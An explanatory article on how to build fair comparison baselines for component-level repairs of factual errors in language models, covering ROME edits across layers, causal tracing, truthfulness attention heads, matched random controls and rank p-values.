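# Designing fair baselines for component-level repairs of factual errors in language models

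## What a component-level repair is and what its baseline must rule out

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given the words "Paris is located in", a well-trained model puts most of its probability on "France". Models also get facts wrong, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, try to find the part responsible. A component-level repair is a change to chosen neurons, attention heads, layers or activation directions that is meant to turn a wrong factual answer into a right one. The diagnosis is the claim that a particular component is responsible for the error. A successful repair is not enough to confirm the diagnosis, because the same change might also have worked elsewhere in the network. A baseline is the set of comparison runs that researchers use to check this.

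### How a transformer completes a factual prompt

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two new vectors for every token and adds them to what is already there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

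$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m$ from its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The running total $h$ is the residual stream.

Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. The model in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all. The MLP works on one position at a time. Its first weight matrix, a grid of numbers set by training, expands the vector into a much longer list. A simple nonlinear function then damps some of the entries, and a second weight matrix shrinks the list back to the original length. Each entry in the long middle list is an MLP neuron. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) examines Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 10,240 neurons in each of its 34 layers, or 348,160 in all. The weights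 stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the activations, the values that flow through them, are new each time.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised account of how a model recalls a fact. In "Michael Jordan plays", a head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and an MLP merges the two into a single feature. The MLP's second matrix then adds whatever training has associated with that feature, including basketball. Another head carries the result to the last position, where the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For "Paris is located in", the recall would happen at "Paris" and the result would travel to "in". Meng and colleagues proposed much the same route based on their experiments, with middle-layer MLPs recalling properties at the last token of the subject and attention in higher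 layers copying them to the end of the prompt.

This process does not guarantee a true answer. As Beckmann notes, the associations that a model forms in training can be wrong. An error might also arise because no head carried the right association forward, or because a later layer outweighed it. The cause of an error therefore needs to be diagnosed.

### Interventions on activations and edits to weights

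Suppose a model completes the Paris prompt with "Italy", and a researcher suspects that ten neurons in layer 12 cause the error. The researcher can intervene on their activations in several ways while the model runs. Ablation replaces the activations with zero or with their average. Scaling multiplies them; Cavus and colleagues used the factors 0, 1 and 2. Patching overwrites them with values from another run, such as one on a prompt that the model gets right. A researcher can also add a direction $v$ to the residual stream with strength $\alpha$, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. None of these methods changes the stored weights, so the old behaviour returns when the intervention stops.

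A weight edit changes a matrix itself and stays in force for every later prompt. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, adds a rank-one matrix (a column multiplied by a row) to one MLP matrix. The gap between the two families is narrower than it looks. If a vector $o$ enters a matrix $W$, then

$$(W + b\,a^\top)\,o = W o + (a \cdot o)\,b,$$

so a rank-one edit amounts to adding the direction $b$ with a strength that depends on the prompt. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* uses this identity to search for the best edit at a chosen set of heads.

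The choice matters for the diagnosis, though. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a module can be important in activation patching even if its own weights don't contain the capability. The module may just pass on what earlier layers computed.

### One success, two claims

The researcher doubles the ten neurons and the model's answer changes from "Italy" to "France". It takes different evidence to show that the intervention improves answers and that the diagnosis was right, though people often take a result like this to prove both. Running the intervention on fresh questions and comparing the results with the unmodified model's is enough to show that it improves answers. To support the diagnosis, the researcher also has to intervene in other places.

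*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) explains that a successful edit at a suggested location doesn't show that success grows with the strength of the evidence for that location, that the edit had to be made there, or that it was the best option. An edit elsewhere might have produced the same change. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats a change in behaviour as much weaker evidence than a precise identification of the mechanism. It also warns that finding the true mechanism does not ensure control over it. A failed repair therefore doesn't show that the diagnosis was wrong.

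One reason for the gap is that networks are redundant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this problem overdetermination, meaning that several pathways can each produce the same behaviour on their own. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases where patching any single carrier of the information produces the behaviour, but ablating any single carrier does not destroy it. In these cases, patching overstates a component's role and ablation understates it.

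### The rival explanations

Perhaps any disturbance of that size would correct the error. If "Italy" leads "France" by 0.41 to 0.39, almost any change that moves the two scores has a fair chance of reversing their order. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this kind of explanation on image classifiers, though they measured damage rather than repair. They compared replacing a block's output with its average against adding the same perturbation with its entries shuffled, which preserves its size but destroys its content. In the smallest MambaVision model, the two did nearly the same damage, with an accuracy difference, averaged over blocks, between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points (a 90% interval). In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real ablation was worse by up to 4.2 points, so the test can detect when content matters.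 The near-tie in MambaVision is partly due to how little damage ablating any single block does there.

Another possibility is that an optimised edit could work at any component, so that the content of the edit matters a great deal and only its location is arbitrary. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* reports that optimised edits at random heads often worked as well as those at 16 heads selected for truthfulness.

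Researchers may also have tried more settings for the targeted intervention than for the baseline. If they try 20 independent settings, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the probability that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon with MRI and, without correcting for multiple comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where uncorrected correlations between the model's activations and the sentiment of 300 film reviews were nominally significant.

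Finally, the report may leave out the failures. An intervention that corrects one wrong answer in ten by accident will produce about 20 successful examples from 200 wrong answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists cherry-picking and missing baselines among the field's standing problems. Here they compound each other, because a reader who sees only the successes can't tell 20 out of 20 from 20 out of 200.

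### The intervention budget

The targeted arm intervenes on the components identified in the diagnosis. A random arm applies the same kind of intervention to components or directions drawn at random under stated constraints. A comparison between them is fair when both have the same intervention budget, meaning the resources each arm may use. This budget has six dimensions.

| Dimension | What it counts | The ten doubled neurons |
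|---|---|---|
| Components touched | Neurons, heads or layers changed | 10 neurons, all in layer 12 |
| Free parameters | Numbers that a person sets or a procedure fits | 1, the scaling factor |
| Perturbation norm | Length of the vector or matrix added | Length of the extra vector that enters the stream |
| Output change | Shift in the model's predictions | Off-target KL, explained below |
| Tuning trials | Configurations compared before the final choice | 20 scaling factors |
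| Attempts | Each configuration on each input, reported or not | 20 × 50 tuning questions + 200 test questions = 1,200 |

A baseline that matches a repair on one dimension can still differ from it on others. Doubling the activations of ten very active neurons adds a much larger vector to the residual stream than doubling those of ten nearly silent ones. The number of free parameters can differ just as widely. Scaling 16 heads by a common factor involves one free parameter, while fitting a 128-entry vector for each head involves 2,048.

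The perturbation norm is ordinary length, so the vector (3, 4) has norm $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Shuffling its entries to get (4, 3) or flipping a sign to get (3, −4) leaves the norm unchanged, which makes both operations convenient controls. But two vectors of equal norm can have very different effects on the output, because later layers amplify some directions and are unaffected by others, so output change needs to be measured separately.

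The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a distribution $P$ before the intervention and $Q$ after it,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

The prompt "The opposite of hot is" has nothing to do with Paris. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.8 and "warm" 0.2 before the intervention, then 0.6 and 0.4 afterwards. KL is then $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.230 - 0.139 = 0.091$. KL would be 0.83 if the intervention had reversed the original probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, and zero if it had changed nothing.

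The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the first example gives 0.105 instead of 0.091. Kousar and Zia put the unmodified model first, while Meng and colleagues put the edited model first in the term that limits ROME's side effects. The off-target KL is the average of this measure over many prompts unrelated to the error. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a chosen direction with random directions under the same off-target KL budget.

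### The comparison arms

The baseline that takes the least effort is the no-op, which catches software faults by running the model through all the intervention code without changing anything, for example by using a scaling factor of 1. Kousar and Zia's no-op gave identical predictions and a KL divergence of $8.0 \times 10^{-7}$, so any divergence much above that in their experiments came from the intervention itself.

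In the random-component arm, the researcher applies the intervention to randomly chosen components. Cavus and colleagues drew the same number of random neurons from each layer as there were suspected neurons in it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends random sets of matched size whenever researchers ablate or isolate components. This arm helps test whether any component would work as well, provided that each random set gets its own optimised edit. If the targeted heads receive a vector fitted to them and the random heads receive one that wasn't, the comparison measures the effect of fitting the vector rather than the effect of choosing those heads.

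A researcher chooses the wrong component deliberately, such as a layer that the diagnosis rules out or the neurons blamed for a different error. It is a stricter test than a randomly chosen component when the diagnosis excludes a plausible alternative. But it is only one case, and a careless or motivated choice can make the baseline too easy to beat.

The random-direction arm changes the same components as the repair but adds a vector of the same norm in an arbitrary direction, which tests whether any disturbance of that size would be enough. This arm should also benefit from selection as much as the targeted arm does. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes a control that achieves this by putting random activations into each attention head, ranking the heads by how well the random values worked, and then patching the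 best ones together. The content-matched control is similar but uses real activations from a different question, which avoids values that the network would never produce.

A whole-model intervention, such as fine-tuning all the weights on the same examples, is given a far larger budget to estimate how much improvement the data and training objective allow. If it repairs 60 of 100 wrong answers and the targeted edit repairs 58, the targeted edit is nearly as effective as one could hope, but its location may still be arbitrary.

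### How many random draws

A single random set may be lucky or unlucky, so researchers draw many and ask where the targeted arm ranks among them. With $B$ random draws, the rank p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random draws at least as good as the targeted arm}}{B + 1}.$$

If the diagnosis is worthless, the targeted set is equivalent to one more random draw, so it ranks first among the $B + 1$ sets with probability $1/(B+1)$. This is the smallest possible p-value, however much better the targeted set performs. With 19 random draws it is 1/20, or .05. With one draw it is 1/2, because a worthless diagnosis would win half the time, so a single draw can't give a useful p-value.

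The added ones are necessary because the plain share of random draws that do as well makes the test too lenient, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If we used the plain share with 20 draws and a threshold of .05, a worthless diagnosis would pass with probability 2/21, or 9.5%.

Adding a few random draws does not always help. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* that the chance of detecting a real effect rises and falls in a sawtooth as the number of draws, $B$, grows. At a threshold of .05, the targeted arm must beat every random draw for any $B$ from 19 to 38, so each extra draw in that range only makes the test harder to pass. At $B = 39$, the targeted arm can lose to one draw and still meet the threshold. They advise fixing $B$ in advance so that $(B+1)$ times the threshold is a whole number,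 which for .05 means 19, 39, 59 and so on.

The p-value is valid only if a worthless targeted set would be equivalent to another random draw. Extra tuning for the targeted arm breaks this assumption, and more random draws don't fix it. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the targeting advantage, which is the targeted arm's effect minus the mean effect of random arms on the same budget. Suppose the ten doubled neurons repair 30 of 100 wrong answers, while 99 random sets repair 28 on average and none reaches 30. Then $p$ is .01, but the targeting advantage is two answers in a hundred.

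## Fact editing with ROME: the same edit applied at other layers

The best-documented baseline that edits the wrong component comes from fact editing. Researchers use Causal Tracing to decide which layer holds a fact, then rewrite the fact at that layer with ROME. Hase and colleagues ran the same rewrite at layers where tracing found little, and it worked about as well. This is evidence against treating a successful edit as confirmation of the diagnosis. But nearly every edit in the comparison succeeded, so a better choice of layer could have improved the results only slightly.

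### Causal Tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced Causal Tracing alongside ROME. It takes three runs of the model on one prompt. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the researcher saves every activation. GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. The third run uses the same noised prompt, except that at one token and one layer the researcher puts back the saved activation and lets the rest of the network continue from there. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

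$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.47, the effect is 0.469/0.922, or about 0.51. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the information is.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. The effect peaked in the middle layers. A second peak, at the end of the prompt in the last layers, is unsurprising because the model predicts its answer from that position.

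Causal tracing locates facts less precisely than it appears to. Restoring one MLP layer has little effect by itself, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers (ten for Meng and colleagues, usually five for Hase and colleagues) and attribute the effect to the middle one. The layer identified also depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one phrasing, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third.

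### What ROME writes, and where

ROME changes the second weight matrix of one MLP, known as the down-projection and written $W$ below. It treats this matrix as a lookup table. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 texts that place random words before the subject. The value $v_*$ is an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer. Gradient descent finds it in at most 25 steps, with a KL penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". A formula then writes the pair into the matrix:

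$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which helps keep the edit from affecting other subjects. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$.

This procedure does not require the layer to have held the old fact, because gradient descent only has to find a vector at that layer that makes the later layers produce the new answer.

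CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, is used to test edits that insert false facts, such as a Space Needle in Paris. Hase and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, so each of their main edits replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These edits test whether a method can change a fact, not whether it can repair an error the model already makes. A layer where such edits work well did not necessarily cause the model's existing errors.

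### How many parameters does a rank-one edit touch?

GPT-J has a model dimension of 4,096 and an MLP dimension of 16,384, according to EleutherAI, which released it. Three different counts can be derived from these figures.

| What one counts | Number for one ROME edit |
|---|---|
| Matrix entries changed | 4,096 × 16,384 = 67,108,864 |
| Numbers that specify a rank-one change | 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 |
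| Numbers fitted to the new answer | 4,096 |

The second figure is the length of the column plus the length of the row. (This overcounts by one, since doubling the column and halving the row gives the same matrix.) The third is even smaller because ROME computes the row from the subject and fits only $v_*$ to the new answer.

When the same edit moves from layer 6 to layer 20, all three counts match because GPT-J's layers have the same shape. They no longer all match when the two arms use different methods. Unrestricted fine-tuning of the same matrix also changes 67 million entries, but it can set each one separately, so it has about 3,277 times as many free numbers as a rank-one edit. A study could therefore truthfully report that both arms changed the same parameters even though the comparison was very unequal.

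When a procedure optimises the edit, the comparison should match the number of free parameters, because this determines how easily the edit can succeed at an arbitrary place. One way is to restrict fine-tuning to a rank-one change too, and to fix its row vector if ROME's is fixed. Ablating or doubling neurons involves almost no fitting, so those comparisons should match the number of components or entries instead. The number of entries is also misleading for MEMIT, ROME's successor, which spreads an edit over several layers. Over five layers of GPT-J, MEMIT changes about 336 million entries but fits only one vector of 4,096 numbers per fact.

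### Editing where the trace is weak

The design of the 2023 experiment by Hase and colleagues is still a good template, although its models are dated. They took 652 facts and ran ROME on GPT-J at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. Earlier researchers had chosen layer 6 as the default based on average tracing results. For each edit, Hase and colleagues computed a rewrite score, the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49/0.98, or 0.5.

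Hase and colleagues found that the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. It should have been positive if tracing located the right place to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores ($R^2 = 0.947$), tracing alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, because if a fact is spread across many layers, there may be no wrong layer to edit. Adding tracing raised $R^2$ only from 0.927 to 0.929. A different diagnosis, which sets MLP outputs to zero and measures the damage, didn't help either.

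Meng and colleagues' earlier results had suggested the opposite. They also ran ROME at different layers, and in GPT-2 XL the edits generalised best around layer 18, inside the region that tracing had identified. Both findings can be true, because middle layers may be good places to edit almost any fact and also have strong traces on average, even if the trace for a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it. A diagnosis of a particular error is a claim about that error, so comparing averages can't test it.

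*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a mechanism for how ROME edits succeed at other layers. The experiments in GPT-2 XL took MLP activations from a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" and put them into "The Eiffel Tower is in". Swapping a layer's whole activation had a negligible effect, but swapping only the part along one optimised direction could change the answer from Paris to Rome. That direction combines a difference between the subjects, which the down-projection normally ignores, with an output that the MLP normally keeps almost constant. The swap therefore makes the MLP write an answer that it normally has no part in producing. In layers 20 to 35, ROME edits closely resembled these one-direction swaps. The whole-activation swap is a useful control for any optimised repair because it involves no optimisation.

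### Four other editing problems

Writing in a falsehood may be the wrong task for a method that traces true facts. Hase and colleagues tried four more tasks, each with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Editing problem | Prompt | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
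| Error Injection (the original) | Normal | Raise "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Raise the answer that the noised prompt produces | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Lower "Spain" | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Raise "Spain" | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Noised subject | Raise "Spain" | 0.032 |

Of these, Fact Amplification is the closest to a repair because it strengthens the right answer, but it starts from facts the model already gets right. For ROME, tracing did not improve predictions of edit success on this task.

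Fact Forcing partly restores the link because it makes the editing task almost the same as tracing. In both, noise is added to the subject and a change at one layer has to restore the true answer. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noised input, since changing the target, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference in the other tasks. The gain was still only 0.003 with ROME, compared with 0.027 for fine-tuning one layer and 0.032 for fine-tuning five. Always choosing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than using the trace to decide where to edit.

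### The ceiling

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except layer 28, the last. Excluding layer 28, editing the right layer can therefore score at most about four points higher on average than editing a wrong one, however accurate the diagnosis.

Layer 28, the last layer, probably supplies most of the variation that layer choice explains, since the other eight layers all score above 96%. The 0.947 is therefore weak evidence that the choice among layers 1 to 25 matters much. ROME writes at the subject's last token, and after layer 28 no attention head remains to carry the new information to the end of the prompt, so an edit there can hardly work for any fact. This makes the last layer a poor wrong-layer baseline, because any diagnosis would beat it.

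A strong edit can hide a real difference between layers. Suppose a false answer starts with log-odds of −6, a probability of about 0.2%. A full-strength edit raises the log-odds by 12 when applied at the diagnosed layer and by 10 when applied at another, and weaker edits raise them proportionally less.

| Strength of both edits | Diagnosed layer | Other layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 points |
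| Half | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 points |
| Quarter | 4.7% | 2.9% | 1.8 points |

The diagnosed layer is 20% more responsive at every edit strength, but the difference is easy to see only with the half-strength edit. An edit that is too weak or too strong can obscure it.

Hase and colleagues chose their methods' settings on 100 facts at layer 6, aiming for high rewrite scores with a cap of 99%. Tuning at layer 6 gave that layer an advantage, which makes the success of the other layers more striking. But aiming for high scores also put the comparison close to the ceiling. To test whether location matters, one could limit the length of $v_* - Wk_*$ until the diagnosed layer succeeds on about half of the tuning facts, then apply the same limit at the other layers, fitting a new $v_*$ at each.

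A fair comparison across layers needs an edit vector fitted separately for each layer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, replaced MLP outputs at each of the layers that MEMIT edits, using 200 CounterFact facts and three models. A vector fitted separately for each layer raised the new answer's probability by nearly 1.0 at all of them. MEMIT instead fits a vector for the last of these layers and gives each earlier one a fraction of it. With those fractions, the gain was close to 1.0 at the last layer but below 0.7 at the others, and below 0.1 at the first. In GPT-J, the first of the six layers received a sixth of a vector fitted for a different layer, so its edit was both smaller and less suited to it. Its lower gain therefore does not by itself show that the last edited layer is special.

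The other remedy is to use stricter metrics. The paraphrase score measures whether the edit still holds when the prompt is reworded, and the neighbourhood score measures whether the model's answers about similar subjects stay the same (if an edit changes which country Paris is in, the model should still place Marseille in France). Researchers need to read the two scores together, because an edit that does nothing gets a perfect neighbourhood score.

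Hase and colleagues also reported paraphrase and neighbour scores. For ROME, adding the tracing effect to layer choice as a predictor raised $R^2$ from 0.279 to 0.303 for paraphrases and from 0.011 to 0.015 for neighbours. The paraphrase gain is 24 times the gain for rewrite scores, so the ceiling on rewrite scores probably obscured part of the relationship between tracing and edit success. The paraphrase gain is still small, and $R^2$ doesn't give the direction of a relationship, so the gain doesn't show that facts with stronger traces were easier to edit. The ceiling makes the rewrite results weaker evidence against Causal Tracing, but the paraphrase and neighbour results don't support using it to choose the edit layer.

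### How researchers have chosen edit layers since

The editing method *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose layers, selecting the six adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model. Others choose layers by trial. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) looked for a single layer that works well for a whole dataset and proposed a way to predict it from gradients without running any edits. They also tested a random choice of layer, a baseline that most editing papers lack. The table gives their scores, in per cent, on a question-answering dataset using a variant of ROME.

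| Model | Rewrite: random layers | Rewrite: selected layer | Rephrase: random layers | Rephrase: selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85.4 | 98.5 | 59.2 | 81.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95.8 | 96.3 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 82.0 | 95.4 | 76.9 | 88.0 |

In LLaMA2, choosing the layer gains only half a point over random layers on the edited question, because random layers already score near the maximum. On rephrased questions, the gain is almost nine points. In Gemma, where random layers score well below the maximum on the edited question, the two gains are similar. The random baseline averages only three layers, so even if the chosen layer beat all three, the rank p-value would be 1/4. One random layer near the end of the network could also pull the average down.

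The scoring is also generous, because Datta and colleagues feed the model the correct preceding words of the target and count how many tokens it gets right. In ordinary use, a model has to continue from its own mistakes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites earlier work in which success rates fell sharply under conditions closer to deployment.

The best layer also depends on the measure. For GPT-2 XL on the same dataset, layer 19 was best for the edited question, layer 17 for rephrasings, and layer 47 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. Layer 47 is the last layer, counting from zero, so an edit there has the least chance to have any effect.

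One of their datasets, WikiBio, is closer to repair because it is meant for correcting what a model already says. The choice of layer mattered more on this dataset. In GPT-2 XL, the layer selected by tracing scored 68.9% on rewriting, the best fixed layer 82.6%, and the best layer for each item 89.0%. WikiBio's texts are long, which may account for some of the extra difficulty. The 89.0% is also inflated, because the search picked each item's layer using the same score it reported.

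Other studies also find that the best layer varies from fact to fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) measured the mismatch between an English edit and the change that the same fact needs in another language, using 82 facts in Llama-3.1-8B. For Hindi, the layer with the smallest mismatch ranged from 4 to 24, and no single layer was best for more than 27 facts. But choosing the best of seven layers for each fact only lowered the mismatch from 0.895 to 0.801.

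Tracing does sometimes identify good places to edit. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits are better and more specific at layers and words with larger tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the traced layers of Gemma 3 was only slightly better than editing the last three layers on basic success (95.2% against 94.8%). The traced layers did better on a finer test of generalisation (75.0% against 70.9%) but worse on the matching test of side effects (17.4% against 19.8%).

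*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared tracing with a direct sweep of edit layers in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the tracing and sweep results followed nearly the same pattern across layers, with a rank correlation of .98, but in Dream they diverged after the early-to-middle layers. Three methods of locating facts agreed closely in both models, so their agreement did not guarantee that they would predict where edits work. Like the sweep by Meng and colleagues, the comparison uses average curves, so it provides little evidence about individual facts.

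Park and Jo chose their edit layers by direct measurement. This is sensible for practical editing, but it counts as tuning in a test of a diagnosis. If the targeted arm uses whichever of 20 layers worked best on a set of tuning facts, a wrong-layer arm fixed at one arbitrary layer is too easy to beat. Either the experimenter must use the diagnosis to choose the layer before making any edits, or the wrong-layer arm must get an equally long search among the layers that the diagnosis excludes.

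## Truthfulness attention heads: giving random heads an equally good edit

ROME edits work even at the wrong layers, partly because the method fits a new vector to each layer. Experiments on attention heads show how much such fitting matters. Researchers tested the same random heads twice, first with vectors from a simple procedure and then with trained vectors.

### Inference-Time Intervention

A model sometimes gives a false answer even though its activations contain information that separates true answers from false ones. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to use this information to make answers more truthful. Their method, ITI, steers a small set of attention heads while the model writes. They tested it mainly on LLaMA-7B, an early open model with 1,024 heads, and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.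 Each question comes with about three true answers and four false ones.

The diagnosis comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The researchers run the model on a question followed by a true or false answer and save each head's output at the last token, a vector of 128 numbers. They train one probe per head to predict from that vector whether the answer is true. The best probe for LLaMA-7B reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out answers, while many did no better than guessing. The heads with the most accurate probes form the targeted arm.

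To build the edit for a chosen head $h$, the researchers average its output over the true answers and subtract its average over the false ones. This mean difference gives a direction $u_h$. They also measure $\sigma_h$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. At every token the model generates, they replace the head's output $o_h$ with

$$o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,u_h.$$

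The strength $\alpha$ is the same for all chosen heads, so each head moves by the same multiple of its usual variation. After testing a range of settings, Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15. Later experiments on random heads used 16.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replies "I have no comment" is perfectly truthful but uninformative. In one set of tests, ITI raised this score from 30.5% to 42.3%. Random directions reached only 31.2%, even at the strength that worked best for them, though they also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less than ITI did (a KL of 0.02 against 0.27). Editing every head reached 35.4%. These results seemed to support the diagnosis, since editing a few selected heads worked better than editing all of them.

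### Random heads with the same recipe

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated the experiment on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. They compared the 16 heads with the most accurate probes against 16 random sets of 16 heads. For each random set, they built a mean-difference vector for every head and tried a range of strengths. The heads chosen by probe accuracy scored much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random sets often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

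With 16 random draws, a rank p-value can't fall below 1/17, or about .06, so the reported p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ must come from a test that makes stronger assumptions. It may be a t-test of whether the average random score differs from the probed heads' score. Such a test can give a very small p-value even when some random sets beat the probed set. For example, if 16 random sets average 30 points with a standard deviation of 4 and the probed set scores 35, the t-test gives a p-value of about .0002. Yet if the scores follow a normal distribution, roughly one random set in ten would beat 35. Wang and Veitch describe a wide gap, so the advantage is probably real, but the reported p-value may exaggerate how unusual the probed heads are.

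### The data that choose the heads also build the vectors

Both arms edited 16 heads with the same recipe, and the edit strength was tuned in each. The comparison was still unequal because ITI uses the same activations to choose heads and to build their vectors. If a head's output barely differs between true and false answers, its probe is inaccurate, so ITI doesn't select it, and its mean-difference vector is mostly noise. A random head is therefore likely to get a worse edit than one chosen for its probe accuracy.

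An idealised head shows how large the problem can be. Suppose its 128 outputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the true averages for the two kinds of answer are a distance $d$ apart. The best possible linear probe is then right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 2,000 answers of each kind, sampling error adds noise to the mean difference, with a squared length of about $128 \times 2/2000 = 0.128$. The cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the true one (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) is then about

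$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 0.128}}.$$

| Distance between averages | Best possible probe accuracy | Cosine similarity to the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 84% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.27 |

The vector for the weakest head points mostly in an arbitrary direction. It isn't necessarily shorter than the others, because ITI sets its length by the spread of the head's outputs, not by the distance between the averages. Matching the perturbation norm would therefore not make the comparison fair. Using half the data to choose the heads and the other half to build the vectors would stop chance noise from favouring the chosen heads, but the vectors for weakly separated heads would still be poor.

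### Training an edit for each set of heads

Wang and Veitch dealt with this by looking for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They rearranged part of TruthfulQA into 6,560 training pairs, each with a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$ to the same question. They then trained the edit with an objective called IPO, which for each pair minimises

$$\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)/\pi_0(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)/\pi_0(y^-)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

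Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for an answer and $\pi$ is the edited model's. The logarithm measures how far the edit has shifted the odds towards the true answer. The second term is a target for that shift, which keeps it from growing without limit. Wang and Veitch tried values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.5 the target is 1, so the odds should grow by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. At 0.1 the target is 5, a factor of about 148.

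The edit itself uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small matrix to add to them. In each layer, a matrix $W$ carries the outputs of the 32 heads into the residual stream. If $o$ is the list of all those outputs, 4,096 numbers in total, a rank-one edit adds

$$(a \cdot o)\,W b$$

to the residual stream. The vector $b$ replaces ITI's mean-difference vectors, and $a \cdot o$ replaces the fixed strength $\alpha$. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch set $b$ to zero everywhere except in the blocks of 128 numbers that belong to those heads.

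They first trained an edit to all 1,024 heads to see how much this kind of edit could achieve. Its answers were almost always both truthful and informative, far better than ITI's. This undercuts the earlier finding that editing every head is worse than editing a few, which depended on the mean-difference recipe. Trained edits to the 16 probed heads did about as well as the edit to all 1,024.

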